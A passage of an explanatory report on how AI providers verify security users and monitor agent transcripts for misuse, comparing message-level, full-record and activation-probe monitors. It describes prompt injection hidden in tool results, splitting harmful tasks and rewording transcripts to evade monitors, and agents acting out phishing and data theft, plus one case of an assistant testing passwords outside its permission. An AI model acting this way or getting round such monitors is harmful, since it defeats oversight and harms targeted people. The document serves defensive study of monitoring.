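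Verifying who the testers are and where they work doesn't establish that the clinic hired them. A provider could ask the user to publish a code on the site to confirm that they control it, but an intruder who had already broken in could do that too. The clinic's permission also may not cover everything the test touches. In the set of 64 sessions, the user acknowledged that one address belonged to a shared hosting service rather than the target, but the assistant later tested passwords against it. The agent therefore has to keep checking its targets against the permission even after the provider has verified the user.

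The Hugging Face case shows why observed context needs interpretation. The guardrails could detect attack commands, but there was only the victim's word that the commands came from its own log. The task itself was still informative, because a timeline of past commands helps an intruder much less than new commands do. A safeguard based on the content of the answer, as Linder and colleagues propose for single requests, might therefore have allowed much of the work without establishing who was asking. A monitor can apply a similar idea over time by tracking what a user has obtained instead of what the user says.

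### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is its public description of how its models should behave. *Introducing the Model Spec*, which accompanied the first draft in 2024, gave fake phishing emails as a dual-use example, since a security company may want them for training the software that protects its customers.

The version of October 29, 2026 says more about context. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions to judge situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection covers how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, adds that the model should not generalise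 too far from a user's history or let it override the details of the current request. When instructions are unclear, the model should ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative.

This advice works better for misunderstandings than for lies. A clarifying question helps when an honest user forgot to mention something, but someone who is lying can invent an answer, as the bulk-mail operator apparently did. Memories are also only as reliable as whoever wrote them.

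Another rule, which applies more directly to false labels, is that the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise, even when someone describes the task as a simulation, a training run or an evaluation. Calling a live camera service a competition exercise would therefore not excuse the consequences of attacking it. How much the rule protects against a lying user depends on whose instructions can override it. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, points out that the Spec describes intended behaviour, and that OpenAI says its deployed models do not yet fully reflect it.

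Anthropic's constitution describes a thought experiment in which 1,000 users send the same message. It can also be used to assess claims of permission, by imagining the 1,000 people who would send the request with that claim attached. Anyone can type such a claim, so it hardly changes the mix of honest and dishonest senders. The claim should therefore not affect the response to a request that is low-risk or too dangerous to answer for anyone. Between those extremes, the claim needs support from something that intruders would find harder to supply.

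The constitution's example of a user who wants a knife to kill their sister shows that some unverified statements deserve a lot of weight. Hardly anyone would falsely claim to want to kill someone, because saying so only makes help less likely. But honest and dishonest users both have a reason to claim they have permission, because that makes help more likely.

Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's principles and rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. For a request to test the clinic's site, this difference probably matters less than whether the clinic agreed to the test. The model can't learn that from either document, so a check by the provider could help in a way that better instructions can't.

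### Wider access for vetted defenders

OpenAI began such checks in February 2026 with a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Individuals could verify their identity automatically to face fewer obstacles in security work, while a small set of organisations received more permissive models. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* states that approved users must still follow its usage policies, and that the programme aims to prevent data theft, the creation or deployment of malware, and destructive or unauthorised testing.

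In April OpenAI announced that it was expanding its trusted-access programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) sets out several tiers. Everyone in the programme gets versions of existing models whose safeguards interrupt dual-use security work less often. The highest tiers also get GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and to examine compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI offered it first to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. Access may be more limited for customers who use zero data retention (OpenAI does not keep their data) and for those who reach the model through another company's platform. In both cases OpenAI can see less of who is using the model and why.

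By June a successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was available to a limited group of "trusted defenders", according to Telecompaper's *OpenAI expands in cybersecurity market with Daybreak partner programme*. OpenAI now provides advanced AI for authorised security work under the name Daybreak. Daybreak's partner programme lets security vendors build OpenAI's tools into their own products and services.

The April terms describe checks on who users are and whether they are security defenders, but not a check that each target's owner has agreed to a test. In the clinic example, these checks correspond to the row with a 1.6% chance of an intruder, not the row with 0.1%. OpenAI therefore still has reason to forbid unauthorised testing and to want to see how approved customers use its models.

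There is little evidence that vetting works. The April announcement credits Codex Security, a tool that monitors code for flaws, with contributing to more than 3,000 fixes of serious vulnerabilities, but the tool is a separate product, so its record does not show that vetting works. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports in November that NATO had used up to 300 billion tokens (the units of text that models process) in a month, which shows demand but not better security. It would be more useful to know how often approved defenders met refusals before and after joining, and how many approved accounts OpenAI later caught misusing its models, but the April announcement gives neither figure.

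OpenAI has an argument for expanding access without waiting for such figures. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October, describes a "defender's window", a limited time to strengthen protections before advanced attack capabilities become widely available. If that is right, slow vetting leaves defenders with less of that time. But while those capabilities are scarce, each wrongly approved account is also more valuable to an attacker.

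Vetting may exclude small teams. The students in the competition that Campbell and colleagues studied had a right to defend their systems, but many might have had no employer to vouch for them. OpenAI says it uses objective criteria and automated identity checks to avoid deciding arbitrarily who may defend themselves, and that it wants to reach legitimate defenders "large and small". In September it also offered defenders $1 billion in credits, aimed at those who could not otherwise afford Daybreak (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is*). The credits do not help a team that fails the checks or first applies during an attack. The partner programme may do more for very small teams if they can use a vendor's product without passing the checks themselves.

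Stolen accounts are a more serious problem, because a thief inherits the trust that the owner earned. Axios reported that some people in the Talos logs appeared to be using companies' AI accounts and access keys without permission. A stolen top-tier account would give them access to the models that refuse least. OpenAI partly addresses this by combining verification with visibility into use. A provider that monitors use can notice when an approved account suddenly starts working on targets unlike its previous ones. Providers should therefore treat approved accounts with less initial suspicion but continue to monitor them.

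That reply is a problem for defenders who handle confidential material. Hugging Face ran its own model, and counted it as a benefit that the attacker's data, including any passwords and keys in it, never left the company's systems. A provider that needs to see the work to trust it can't offer the same privacy. Cisco Talos' *Sorry, I can't help with that* argues that each organisation should be able to choose its own guardrails. In its article on the safety penalty, Talos suggests several ways to do this, such as renting private capacity, sharing a model across an industry, or automatically passing refused requests to a less restricted model.

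For a skilled team with its own hardware, this is probably the most dependable option during a breach. It also removes the provider's checks, and criminals can do the same. Talos advises security teams to start by measuring how often their current models refuse. Teams that later join a vetted programme could then compare refusal rates before and after joining, a comparison missing from OpenAI's announcement.

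## One message or the whole transcript: a 2026 benchmark of monitors

Incident reports rarely show how much a wider view would have helped, because nobody runs both a narrow monitor and a wide one on the same case. In October 2026 Pramod and colleagues published a benchmark that allows this comparison. They tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 synthetic transcripts of an AI agent at work. Monitors caught more misuse when they read the whole conversation than when they read one message. But the results also depended on what the monitor had to judge, and one of the monitors that caught the most misuse was poor at identifying when the harm began.

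### The transcripts and the monitors

The first part of the benchmark consists of split tasks. Pramod and colleagues took 582 harmful tasks and 583 harmless ones from an earlier dataset, DecomposedHarm, which divides each harmful goal into three to thirteen requests. The dataset contained only the user's side of the conversation, so Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, wrote the agent's replies and tool calls. It also made up the tool results, since no tools were run.

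The benchmark also includes two variations on the harmful transcripts. In 582 transcripts, harmless requests come between the harmful ones. In another 1,644, the agent gets partway through the task and then refuses. The remaining 2,828 transcripts cover a different threat, prompt injection, in which the user is honest but a tool result, such as an email, contains instructions that an outsider planted for the agent.

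Gemma could see the harmful goal while it wrote, so its wording might have revealed the goal to the monitors. To check, the researchers had it rewrite 50 harmful transcripts without seeing the goal. The monitor they tested flagged 40 of the rewritten transcripts, compared with 42 of the originals, so this leak seems to matter little. But one model still wrote every reply and tool result, and real transcripts may contain fewer or different clues.

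Each monitor reads a transcript as it unfolds and gives suspicion scores from 1 to 10. It flags the transcript the first time a score reaches a chosen threshold. Fourteen of the monitors are general-purpose models with different prompts, and the other three use guard models, which are trained specifically to recognise unsafe text. Four of the prompted monitors matter most here.

| Monitor | What it reads | What it rates |
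|---|---|---|
| Single-message | The agent's current message | How harmful the action in that message is |
| Full-record | Everything so far, after every message from anyone | How malicious the tasks are when taken together |
| Latest-action | Everything so far, after each of the agent's messages | How malicious the agent's current action is |
| Quotation | The user's opening message and passages quoted from the record | How suspicious the agent's behaviour is |

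The quotation monitor calls the model twice. The first call picks out at least five relevant passages, and the second scores them without access to the rest of the transcript. The design comes from earlier research in which monitors sometimes did better when they were shown less.

### What the full record added

When Gemma 4 monitored the full transcript instead of one message, its AUC on split tasks rose from 0.904 to 0.960. With false positives held to 10% of harmless transcripts, its recall, the share of harmful transcripts it caught, rose from 78% to 96%. Pramod and colleagues ran both monitors with eight other models, and the AUC rose for each.

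A recall of 78% is high for a monitor that reads one message at a time, probably because many of these tasks include an openly harmful step, such as logging in with somebody else's password. The definition of decomposition allows such steps. The benchmark may therefore understate how much context helps when every step looks ordinary, as most did in the Moscow purchasing office.

A false-positive rate of 10% would be far too high for general traffic. If 1 transcript in 10,000 were harmful, the full-record monitor would raise about 1,050 flags for each harmful transcript it caught, and the single-message monitor about 1,280. The researchers also examined a 2% limit for three of the four monitors (all but the quotation monitor) on both threats. Five of the six combinations had no usable threshold at that limit, because too many harmless transcripts had received scores at the very top of the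 scale.

The full record also costs more to read, because the monitor rereads the conversation each time a message arrives. For *n* messages of equal length, it reads

1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2

messages in total. A harmful transcript in the main set has about 30 messages, which comes to 465, whereas a monitor that reads each message once reads at most 30.

A provider can save money by using a smaller model. With Qwen3.5 2B, the smallest model in the study, the full-record monitor still had an AUC of 0.941 on split tasks. Longer reasoning was not worth the extra cost. The researchers tested four prompts from earlier work with and without step-by-step reasoning. On Gemma, reasoning made the monitor's output 49 to 80 times as long and raised the AUC by at most 0.036. On Qwen3.6 27B, it lowered the AUC with all four prompts.

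### The harm window

AUC and recall don't depend on where in a harmful transcript a monitor raises a flag. But if an agent is stealing data, a flag is much less useful once the data is gone. Pramod and colleagues therefore also measured whether the first flag fell inside what they call the harm window.

In one of their transcripts, for example, a user gives an agent a series of small jobs involving a fictional company over 72 messages, numbered from 0.

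| Message | What happens |
|---|---|
| 14 | The agent drafts an email designed to obtain employees' passwords |
| 24 | The user asks the agent to send it |
| 25 | The agent commits to sending it |
| 41–44 | The agent collects the passwords from the replies |
| 51 | The agent logs in as an employee |
| 67 | The agent commits to mailing the company's financial data to an outside address |
| 68 | A tool call sends the data |

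The window opens at the first message in which the agent commits to something harmful in itself, which is message 25. It closes when the agent carries out the overall goal, at message 68. The draft at message 14 doesn't open the window because an unsent draft has not yet hurt anyone. If *E* is the opening message, *X* the closing one and *t* the monitor's first flag, the monitor gets credit only when

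*E* ≤ *t* ≤ *X*.

This window is 44 messages wide, while the median for split tasks is 10.

Claude Opus 5, rather than a human, judged where each window opens, without seeing the stated goal or the original dataset's mark of when the goal came within reach. It found no concretely harmful action in 105 of the 1,164 harmful transcripts, so the researchers left these out of the recall and timing figures. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from another company, relabelled a sample of 40 transcripts and chose the same message in 27 (67.5%). The two models disagreed mainly about whether an action was harmful, not about where it happened. An error of a message or two can turn a timely flag into an early one, so the timing results are less certain than the AUC, which does not depend on these labels.

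The table gives Gemma's results on split tasks. The last two columns show the share of harmful transcripts in which the first flag fell inside the window.

| Monitor | AUC | Recall | In window, most favourable threshold | In window, threshold set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-message | 0.904 | 78% | 33% | 33% |
| Full-record | 0.960 | 96% | 17% | 4% |
| Latest-action | 0.952 | 94% | 43% | 26% |
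| Quotation | 0.953 | 93% | 50% | 36% |

The two timing columns differ because of how the researchers chose the thresholds. For the main results, they used the results they already had to pick the threshold for each monitor that put the most first flags in the window while keeping false positives within 10%. With a stricter threshold, a monitor can pass over a weak early alarm, so its first flag comes later and falls in the window, but it may miss other transcripts altogether. The 96% recall and the 17% for timing may therefore come from different thresholds.

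A provider has to choose its threshold before it knows which transcripts are harmful. To simulate this, the researchers set thresholds using only 58 harmless transcripts and repeated this with 500 random selections. The last column gives the averages. Among these four, the quotation monitor stayed first and the full-record monitor stayed last, but the single-message monitor now ranked above the latest-action monitor. In a single test of this kind with Qwen3.6, the latest-action monitor was slightly ahead, at 40% to 36%. The benchmark therefore gives strong evidence that the full-record monitor's timing is poor by this measure, but it does not settle whether the latest-action monitor's timing is better than the single-message monitor's.

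### Why most misplaced flags were early

Late flags were rare. In one test with thresholds set in advance, the full-record monitor raised its first flag before the window in 89% of harmful transcripts and after it in 1%. It never flagged another 6%.

Part of the reason is that the full-record monitor scores the user's messages as well as the agent's. In the phishing transcript, it could flag the user's request at message 24, one message before the agent agreed to it, and get no credit. When Pramod and colleagues counted only the scores on the agent's messages, the share of first flags in the window rose from 17% to 41%, almost as high as for the latest-action monitor. A flag at message 24 would have been early enough to stop the email. The argument for giving it no credit is that the agent might still have refused.

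The other reason is that monitors reacted to preparation. The researchers examined 21 early flags from three monitors. Eighteen were on steps such as drafting a phishing message, forging a document or profiling a private person, which the labelling rules exclude until the agent uses the result. Two were on steps that were already harmful, so the label was probably late. One was a plain mistake, where the monitor flagged the agent for reading its own user's mailbox. Opening the window four messages sooner raised the share of timely flags by 14 to 27 percentage points in the five monitors they compared.

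An early flag can also be a false alarm that happens to fall on a harmful transcript. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor with 847 fixed patterns on transcripts of coding agents that violate their instructions. The monitor flagged 86% of the harmful transcripts, but more than three-quarters of its alerts were on harmless code that came before any violation, and its timing was no better than chance.

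Much of the evidence in these tasks arrives early, and the full-record monitor uses it. Luck can't explain most of its early flags in the Gemma results. At the threshold that produced the 89%, the monitor flagged 8% of harmless transcripts. If the early parts of harmful transcripts had looked like ordinary work, it should have flagged roughly 8% of them at that stage too. In the test with 50 rewritten transcripts, the first eight messages of the originals were enough for an AUC of 0.885.

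Researchers disagree on whether to reward such flags. *DreamGuard* (2026), which describes a monitor for AI agents, counts a flag as a success only if it comes before the first hazardous step. It also reports how many steps before that point the flag came. Felicia and colleagues give credit only for flags on the first harmful step or within three steps after it. The next table applies the three rules to the phishing transcript, treating message 25 as the first harmful step.

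| First flag | Pramod and colleagues | *DreamGuard* | Felicia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message 14, the draft | Too early | Success | Too early |
| Message 25, the agent commits to sending it | Success | Too late | Success |
| Message 67, the agent commits to mailing the data | Success | Too late | Too late |
| Message 71, after the data has gone | Too late | Too late | Too late |

A monitor could therefore improve its score under one rule by doing worse under another. The *DreamGuard* rule has some appeal for misuse by the user, because a provider that stops a phisher at the draft prevents all of the later harm. But the evidence is weaker at that point. A company that trains its staff to recognise phishing needs the same draft, and a reviewer who sees the transcript at message 14 can't yet tell which kind of user this is. Pramod and colleagues describe their harmless transcripts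 as ordinary multi-step tasks, so their false-positive rates may not reflect how often monitors would stop legitimate work that closely resembles an attack.

An early flag that blocks the agent loses an honest user their work, but the user may not notice one that only leads a monitor to watch the session more closely. In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor that can let an agent continue, ask a question or stop it. Their window for intervening runs from when the risk first becomes visible to the last step where stopping would still prevent the harm. Training rewards asking most until the agent breaks a rule, and stopping most from then on. Asking first seems a sensible response to a phishing draft, although a question does little to stop a user who is prepared to lie.

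Gu and colleagues also show that a monitor can easily prevent harm by flagging too much. Two monitors built to judge entire runs let only 5% and 8% of harmful runs through, but they flagged 65% and 59% of the safe ones. The larger version of *StepSafe* struck a better balance. It let 22% of harmful runs through and flagged 25% of safe ones, which is still well above the 10% limit in the benchmark of Pramod and colleagues.

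### Instructions hidden in tool results

In the benchmark's second threat, the attacker is someone other than the user. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise some emails, one of which contains an instruction to send money to a stranger. Pramod and colleagues took 947 combinations of a user's task and a planted task from AgentDojo, a set of tests for this kind of attack. Gemma continued them in three ways: the agent carries out both tasks, carries out only the planted one, or ignores the planted one and finishes the user's task, which counts as harmless.

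| Monitor | AUC on split tasks | AUC on hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Single-message | 0.904 | 0.921 |
| Full-record | 0.960 | 0.521 |
| Latest-action | 0.952 | 0.985 |
| Quotation | 0.953 | 0.990 |

The full-record monitor did little better than guessing. It gave the highest score to 63% of the harmless transcripts, so no threshold could bring its false-positive rate below that level. Every transcript in this part of the benchmark, harmless or not, contains a planted instruction, so a monitor that rates the content of the conversation finds something malicious in all of them. The latest-action monitor reads the same record but rates how the agent responds to the instruction.

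Changing the question lowered the AUC on split tasks by only 0.008. The same change also worked with a prompt from earlier research. When the researchers added the agent's messages to what the monitor read and asked it to judge the latest action, its AUC on hidden instructions rose from 0.511 to 0.852 with Gemma and from 0.617 to 0.987 with Qwen3.6. On hidden instructions, what the monitor was asked to judge affected its AUC more than how much of the conversation it could see.

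The 0.521 comes partly from how the benchmark defines harm. A monitor that flags an email with a planted instruction has found a real attack even if the agent ignored it, and a provider might well want to know about it. The figure shows that judging content can't distinguish attacks that succeeded from attacks that failed. This part of the benchmark contains no ordinary sessions, so it can't show how well the full-record monitor would distinguish them from attacked ones.

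Judging actions alone doesn't distinguish misuse by the user from prompt injection. An agent that sends stolen data does the same thing whether its user or a planted instruction told it to, so a provider that banned every account with a harmful action would also ban the victims of prompt injection. When an action is flagged, someone still has to read the record to find out where the instruction came from.

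Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier the company uses to check potentially risky actions by its coding agent, Claude Code, before they run. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. Leaving out the tool results keeps any instructions planted in them from reaching the classifier, and leaving out the explanations prevents the agent from persuading it to approve something dangerous.

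The classifier did worse on a test of actions that went beyond what the user wanted when Anthropic gave it the missing material. Anthropic's explanation is that a shorter record is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's account to influence the decision. The classifier missed the fewest dangers when Anthropic removed the user's messages along with that material, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for, because it had no record of what they had allowed.

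In Anthropic's tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. A false alarm usually leads to just one retry, because Claude sees the reason for the block and tries another way. A person takes over only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The 0.4% rate applies to each action, so a long session is quite likely to include a false alarm. If errors were independent, a session with 100 harmless actions would have a 33% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰).

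Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports later tests of the classifier. In one, Anthropic placed dangerous commands in front of 1,053 paid testers, who blocked 14% of them, while the classifier blocked 89%. In another, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent with hidden instructions succeeded, but this is weak evidence about the classifier because Anthropic's latest models resisted more than 99.9% of the attacks without it. In a trial with the safety organisation Apollo Research, the share of Apollo's synthetic attacks that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7% when Anthropic gave it a few well-chosen facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. The classifier did worse when it was given a longer transcript.

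Auto mode is designed for an honest user whose agent might go wrong, so what the agent may do depends mainly on what the user wants. In the phishing transcript, the agent did what the user asked. Letting the agent retry after a block would also make less sense there, since it would give a misuser another chance. A provider that wants to detect misuse by its own users needs a monitor that also assesses the user's purpose.

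### Requests that the agent refused

Pramod and colleagues also tested whether monitors notice that an agent has declined to do harm. They made three shortened copies of each of 548 harmful transcripts. In one copy, the agent refuses at the point where the harm window would have opened. In the others, it refuses at the final goal or somewhere in between.

If the agent refuses at the start of the window, it has done nothing that the labels count as harmful, so the researchers treat any flag as a false positive. Monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28–48% of these transcripts on most models, although their thresholds allowed false positives on only 10% of ordinary harmless transcripts. Nearly all of these flags came before the refusal, in response to the same kind of preparation that caused early flags elsewhere.

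The full-record monitor flagged 82–99% of the refused cases on nine of the ten models. It usually scored the refusal itself at 8 or more out of 10. A refusal often names the suspected harm, for example by saying that the requests appear to be part of a fraud. A monitor that rates the purpose of the tasks counts this as further evidence of fraud, even though the agent has just prevented it.

Whether these flags are mistakes depends on the monitor's purpose. If the purpose is to stop harmful actions, there is nothing left to stop after a refusal, and reviewing the case takes a human reviewer's time away from attacks in progress. But the flags are useful for finding misusers, because the user did make the requests. With the Iranian actor in Anthropic's 2026 report, for example, a record of Claude's earlier refusals would have been a good reason to examine the later, smaller sessions more closely.

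Refused requests are therefore better recorded in a user's history than raised as urgent alerts. The monitors that judged actions usually scored harmful transcripts higher than the copies in which the agent refused at the start of the window (AUC 0.76 to 0.91), so their scores offer some help in separating the two. A provider could set a high threshold for interrupting a session and a lower one for keeping a note, but it would then also keep notes on many innocent people.

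### Harmless requests in between, and attempts to evade

A misuser can try to hide a split task among unrelated work. To imitate this, Pramod and colleagues inserted a harmless request into about half of the gaps between harmful ones, which lengthened the average transcript from 30 messages to 42. The added requests made little difference to the monitors' performance. With Gemma, recall fell by 1 to 5 percentage points on every monitor, and the AUC changed by at most 0.012. The share of first flags inside the harm window changed by −5 to +3 points, and the quotation and latest-action monitors remained the best two.

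The extra requests diluted the evidence, but they came from ordinary tasks and were not chosen to make the harmful steps look innocent. A more careful misuser might add requests that support a cover story, such as questions about how to run a phishing drill. The transcripts were also short, and hiding a few harmful steps in a very long session may be much more effective.

The researchers ran one small test of a more determined attacker. For each threat, they took 40 transcripts that a monitor had caught and had Gemma reword them while keeping the harmful actions. Gemma had up to five tries and received the monitor's reasons as feedback. With the latest-action monitor set to a 10% false-positive rate, one reworded split task escaped detection, and none of the transcripts with hidden instructions did. At most 5 of the 40 escaped in any version of the experiment.

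Such low numbers are to be expected when the attacker can change the words but not the actions, especially against a monitor that judges actions. Pramod and colleagues contrast them with SLEIGHT-Bench, a set of 40 attacks that other researchers designed to get past monitors. A monitor based on Claude Opus 4.6, set to a 1% false-positive rate, never caught 20 of the 40 in ten trials. In those attacks, the agent was the adversary and could choose actions that fitted its cover story. A person misusing an agent has less control over it, but can still change the plan after a refusal and try again, which a stored transcript can't reproduce.

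## Finding the harmful part of a long agent session

Monitors that read the whole transcript become expensive in long sessions, and a single rating for the conversation doesn't show a provider which part was harmful. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes Reflection AI's Iris Cyber Probe, which is designed to avoid both problems. The probe uses the model's internal computation instead of its text and gives a new score at every token.

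### Activations and probes

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer receives a long list of numbers, adds its own result and passes the list on. These numbers, called activations, reflect both the token and the text before it. The model already computes them to choose its next token.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to recognise something in the activations, such as a harmful request. The simplest kind computes

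score = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where *h* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) uses a probe of this kind at a single point, the last token before the model starts to write, so it can score a reply before any of it exists.

Probes need little extra compute because they reuse activations the monitored model has already produced. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) assumes that obtaining these activations takes no extra compute when the model is already answering a user. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that simple probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the monitored model.

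The Iris Cyber Probe reads the activations of Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model whose weights Reflection released in October 2026, according to Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*. At each token, the probe takes 5,120 activations from one layer, reduces them to 64 features and uses these to update a memory of 128 numbers, from which it computes the score. The memory follows a standard design called minGRU, which updates each of the 128 numbers by the rule

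*m*ₜ = (1 − *g*ₜ) × *m*ₜ₋₁ + *g*ₜ × *c*ₜ.

Here *m*ₜ₋₁ is the old value, *c*ₜ is a new value computed from the current token, and *g*ₜ, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the old value to replace. When *g*ₜ is close to 0, the probe keeps what it has stored. The memory never grows, so a token late in a long session takes no more computation to process than the first.

A probe without memory scores each token from that token's activations alone, but Beam's activations already carry some information about earlier text. Comparing probes with and without memory therefore shows what a separate memory adds to that information. This differs from comparing monitors that read one message with monitors that read the full record.

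### Harmful passages and harmful transcripts

Alfano and colleagues tested the probe on 6,282 transcripts of AI agents. About half came from deployment, a third from simulated attacks that the researchers generated automatically, and the rest from outside suppliers. The median transcript had about 19,000 tokens and the longest had 221,000. An AI judge divided each transcript into passages, each containing a distinct request, action or explanation, and labelled them by answering a fixed set of policy questions. It left a passage unlabelled if its uncertain answers pointed to different verdicts. It found at least one harmful passage in 2,828 transcripts.

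The researchers set each monitor's thresholds on separate transcripts so that it flagged at most 5% of the harmless ones. The table compares the Iris probe with a memoryless probe and Kimi K3, a general-purpose model given the written policy and the text up to the end of each passage.

| Monitor | Harmful passages found | Harmless passages flagged | Harmful transcripts found | Harmless transcripts flagged |
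|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Cyber Probe | 93.1% | 10.8% | 94.1% | 5.4% |
| Probe without memory | 83.3% | 8.7% | 92.7% | 5.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.7% | 7.2% | 92.6% | 5.9% |

All three found nearly the same share of harmful transcripts, so the Iris probe's advantage is in finding the harmful passages within them. The gap was widest for passages in which the agent helped with something harmful. The probe found 92.4% of these, and Kimi K3 found 67.5%. The probe found 94.7% of harmful requests from users, and Kimi K3 found 84.9%.

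The probe also flagged more harmless passages than Kimi K3, which accounts for part of the probe's lead. Partial AUC is a fairer comparison. It covers only false-positive rates up to 10% and is rescaled so that guessing still scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The probe still led by a wide margin, with 0.884 to Kimi K3's 0.781. These scores correspond to an average recall of 78% and 58% over that range.

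Some of the remaining gap may reflect how the researchers made the labels. The same judging process labelled the training and test passages, so the probe learned from about a million examples of how the judge applied the policy, whereas Kimi K3 had only the policy. The judge could also make several model calls for each label, while Kimi K3 had one. The probe's score measures agreement with this judge, which is not quite the same as detecting harm.

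The judge's labels also make the false alarm rate hard to interpret. The probe flagged 0.8% of the passages in completely harmless transcripts, but 21% of the passages labelled harmless in harmful transcripts. When the researchers read flagged passages from the latter group, many appeared to be harmful, so the judge had probably missed some harm. A memory that carries a high score from one passage into the next would produce the same pattern, and the researchers don't report how many of the flags each explanation accounts for.

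The probe's first flag fell within the first harmful passage in 56% of harmful transcripts, before it in 10% and after it in 28%. It never flagged the other 6%. These shares are not comparable with the harm-window results, because here a harmful request counts as harm even if the agent has not yet agreed to it. A late flag may still prevent most of the damage if the first harmful passage was only a request, but Alfano and colleagues do not report how many late flags were of this kind.

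### How much the memory added

The probe with memory found 9.8 percentage points more of the harmful passages than the probe without, but only 1.4 points more of the harmful transcripts. The differences grew to 14.7 points for passages and 4.5 points for transcripts with stricter thresholds, which were meant to flag at most 1% of harmless transcripts. At these thresholds, both probes flagged about 1% of the harmless test transcripts.

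We can't attribute all of these differences to memory, because the probe without memory also read a later layer of Beam, used twice as many features and had different training settings. The researchers chose its layer and training settings because they worked best on validation data, so comparing the two finished designs was reasonable. Isolating the effect of memory would require two probes that are otherwise identical.

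The information a probe keeps from earlier tokens seems to matter as much as whether it keeps any. Three more probes with some form of memory also ranked passages better than the probe without memory, with partial AUCs of 0.871 to 0.878 against 0.835, but a fourth did worse, at 0.786. The fourth keeps a weighted average over all tokens so far, which may respond too slowly in a long session when harmful work starts or stops.

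The advantage also disappeared on a separate test of isolated requests, where there was no earlier conversation to remember. The probes with and without memory had partial AUCs of 0.867 and 0.866. We would expect this if memory helps by carrying information between passages, although the two tests also differ in other ways. Memory probably helps to locate harm, but nobody has cleanly measured how much. It adds much less to detecting harmful transcripts, where a probe needs to recognise only one harmful passage and Beam's own activations supply much of the context.

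### Labels on passages and labels on transcripts

In another experiment, Alfano and colleagues trained pairs of probes that had the same memory design and differed only in their training labels. One probe in each pair learned from labels on passages, and the other learned from a single label per transcript that recorded whether the transcript contained any harm. The table gives the range of partial AUCs over three pairs.

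| Training labels | Locating harmful requests | Locating harmful assistance | Detecting harmful transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | 0.889–0.900 | 0.843–0.863 | 0.939–0.947 |
| Whole transcripts | 0.596–0.654 | 0.614–0.624 | 0.950–0.960 |

The training rule may explain this. Suppose only the seventh of ten passages in a session is harmful. If each passage has its own label, the other nine are examples of harmless text, and training penalises the probe for scoring them high. The probe therefore has to learn what distinguishes the seventh passage from those around it, and its score should fall again if the agent refuses or moves on to other work.

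When the whole transcript has one label, all ten passages belong to an example marked harmful, so a high score on the second passage reduces the training error as much as a high score on the seventh. The probe can therefore learn from anything that tends to accompany misuse, such as an odd set of opening instructions, even when the passage containing it is harmless. Such clues make the probe poor at locating the harm, but they help it detect whether the transcript contains any, which is what it was trained to do.

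These clues can be misleading if they are peculiar to the dataset. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) warns that even a detector with an AUC of 0.998 may not have identified the malicious content. A probe trained on transcripts may therefore rank test examples very well but fail on traffic where misuse comes with different clues.

Transcript labels may be enough for a provider that only wants to choose conversations for review. Anthropic already uses a whole-conversation check for a similar purpose. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude assesses each conversation after it responds, reusing computation it has already stored. At a 1% false-positive rate, this check flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful. A provider that wants to interrupt an agent mid-task and then let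 harmless work continue, however, needs to know where in the session the harm occurs.

### A destructive request in a routine job

One synthetic transcript in the test set shows how earlier steps can make a harmful request look ordinary. A user tells an agent to resume "offboarding" (shutting down) a billing system, starting by checking that the system is reachable and listing what the agent will wipe. The agent does so, and the user replies that the result matches expectations. The user then asks for a "sanitization pass" that overwrites an accounting ledger so that nobody can recover it. Because the job already has a name and a list of what to wipe, destroying the ledger looks like a routine next step.

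The Iris probe did not flag the first request, but it flagged the second one and the agent's response to it. Kimi K3 had the same earlier text but flagged neither of those two passages. It estimated a 55% chance that the request broke the policy and a 50% chance that the response did, below its thresholds of 63% and 73%. Lower thresholds would have flagged too many harmless transcripts. Kimi K3 did not explain its scores, so Alfano and colleagues draw no conclusion about why it missed the two passages. The routine steps may have lowered its scores, but one selected example can't establish that.

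The example is also less clear-cut than the label suggests. Companies wipe systems they retire, sometimes deliberately beyond recovery, and the published excerpts do not show whether the user had the right to destroy this ledger. The full session may not show it either, as with the ownership of lemonhope's firewall. Even so, the probe's flag marked the right place for the agent to pause, since backing up the ledger or asking its owner to confirm would be of little use after the deletion.

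### Longer sessions

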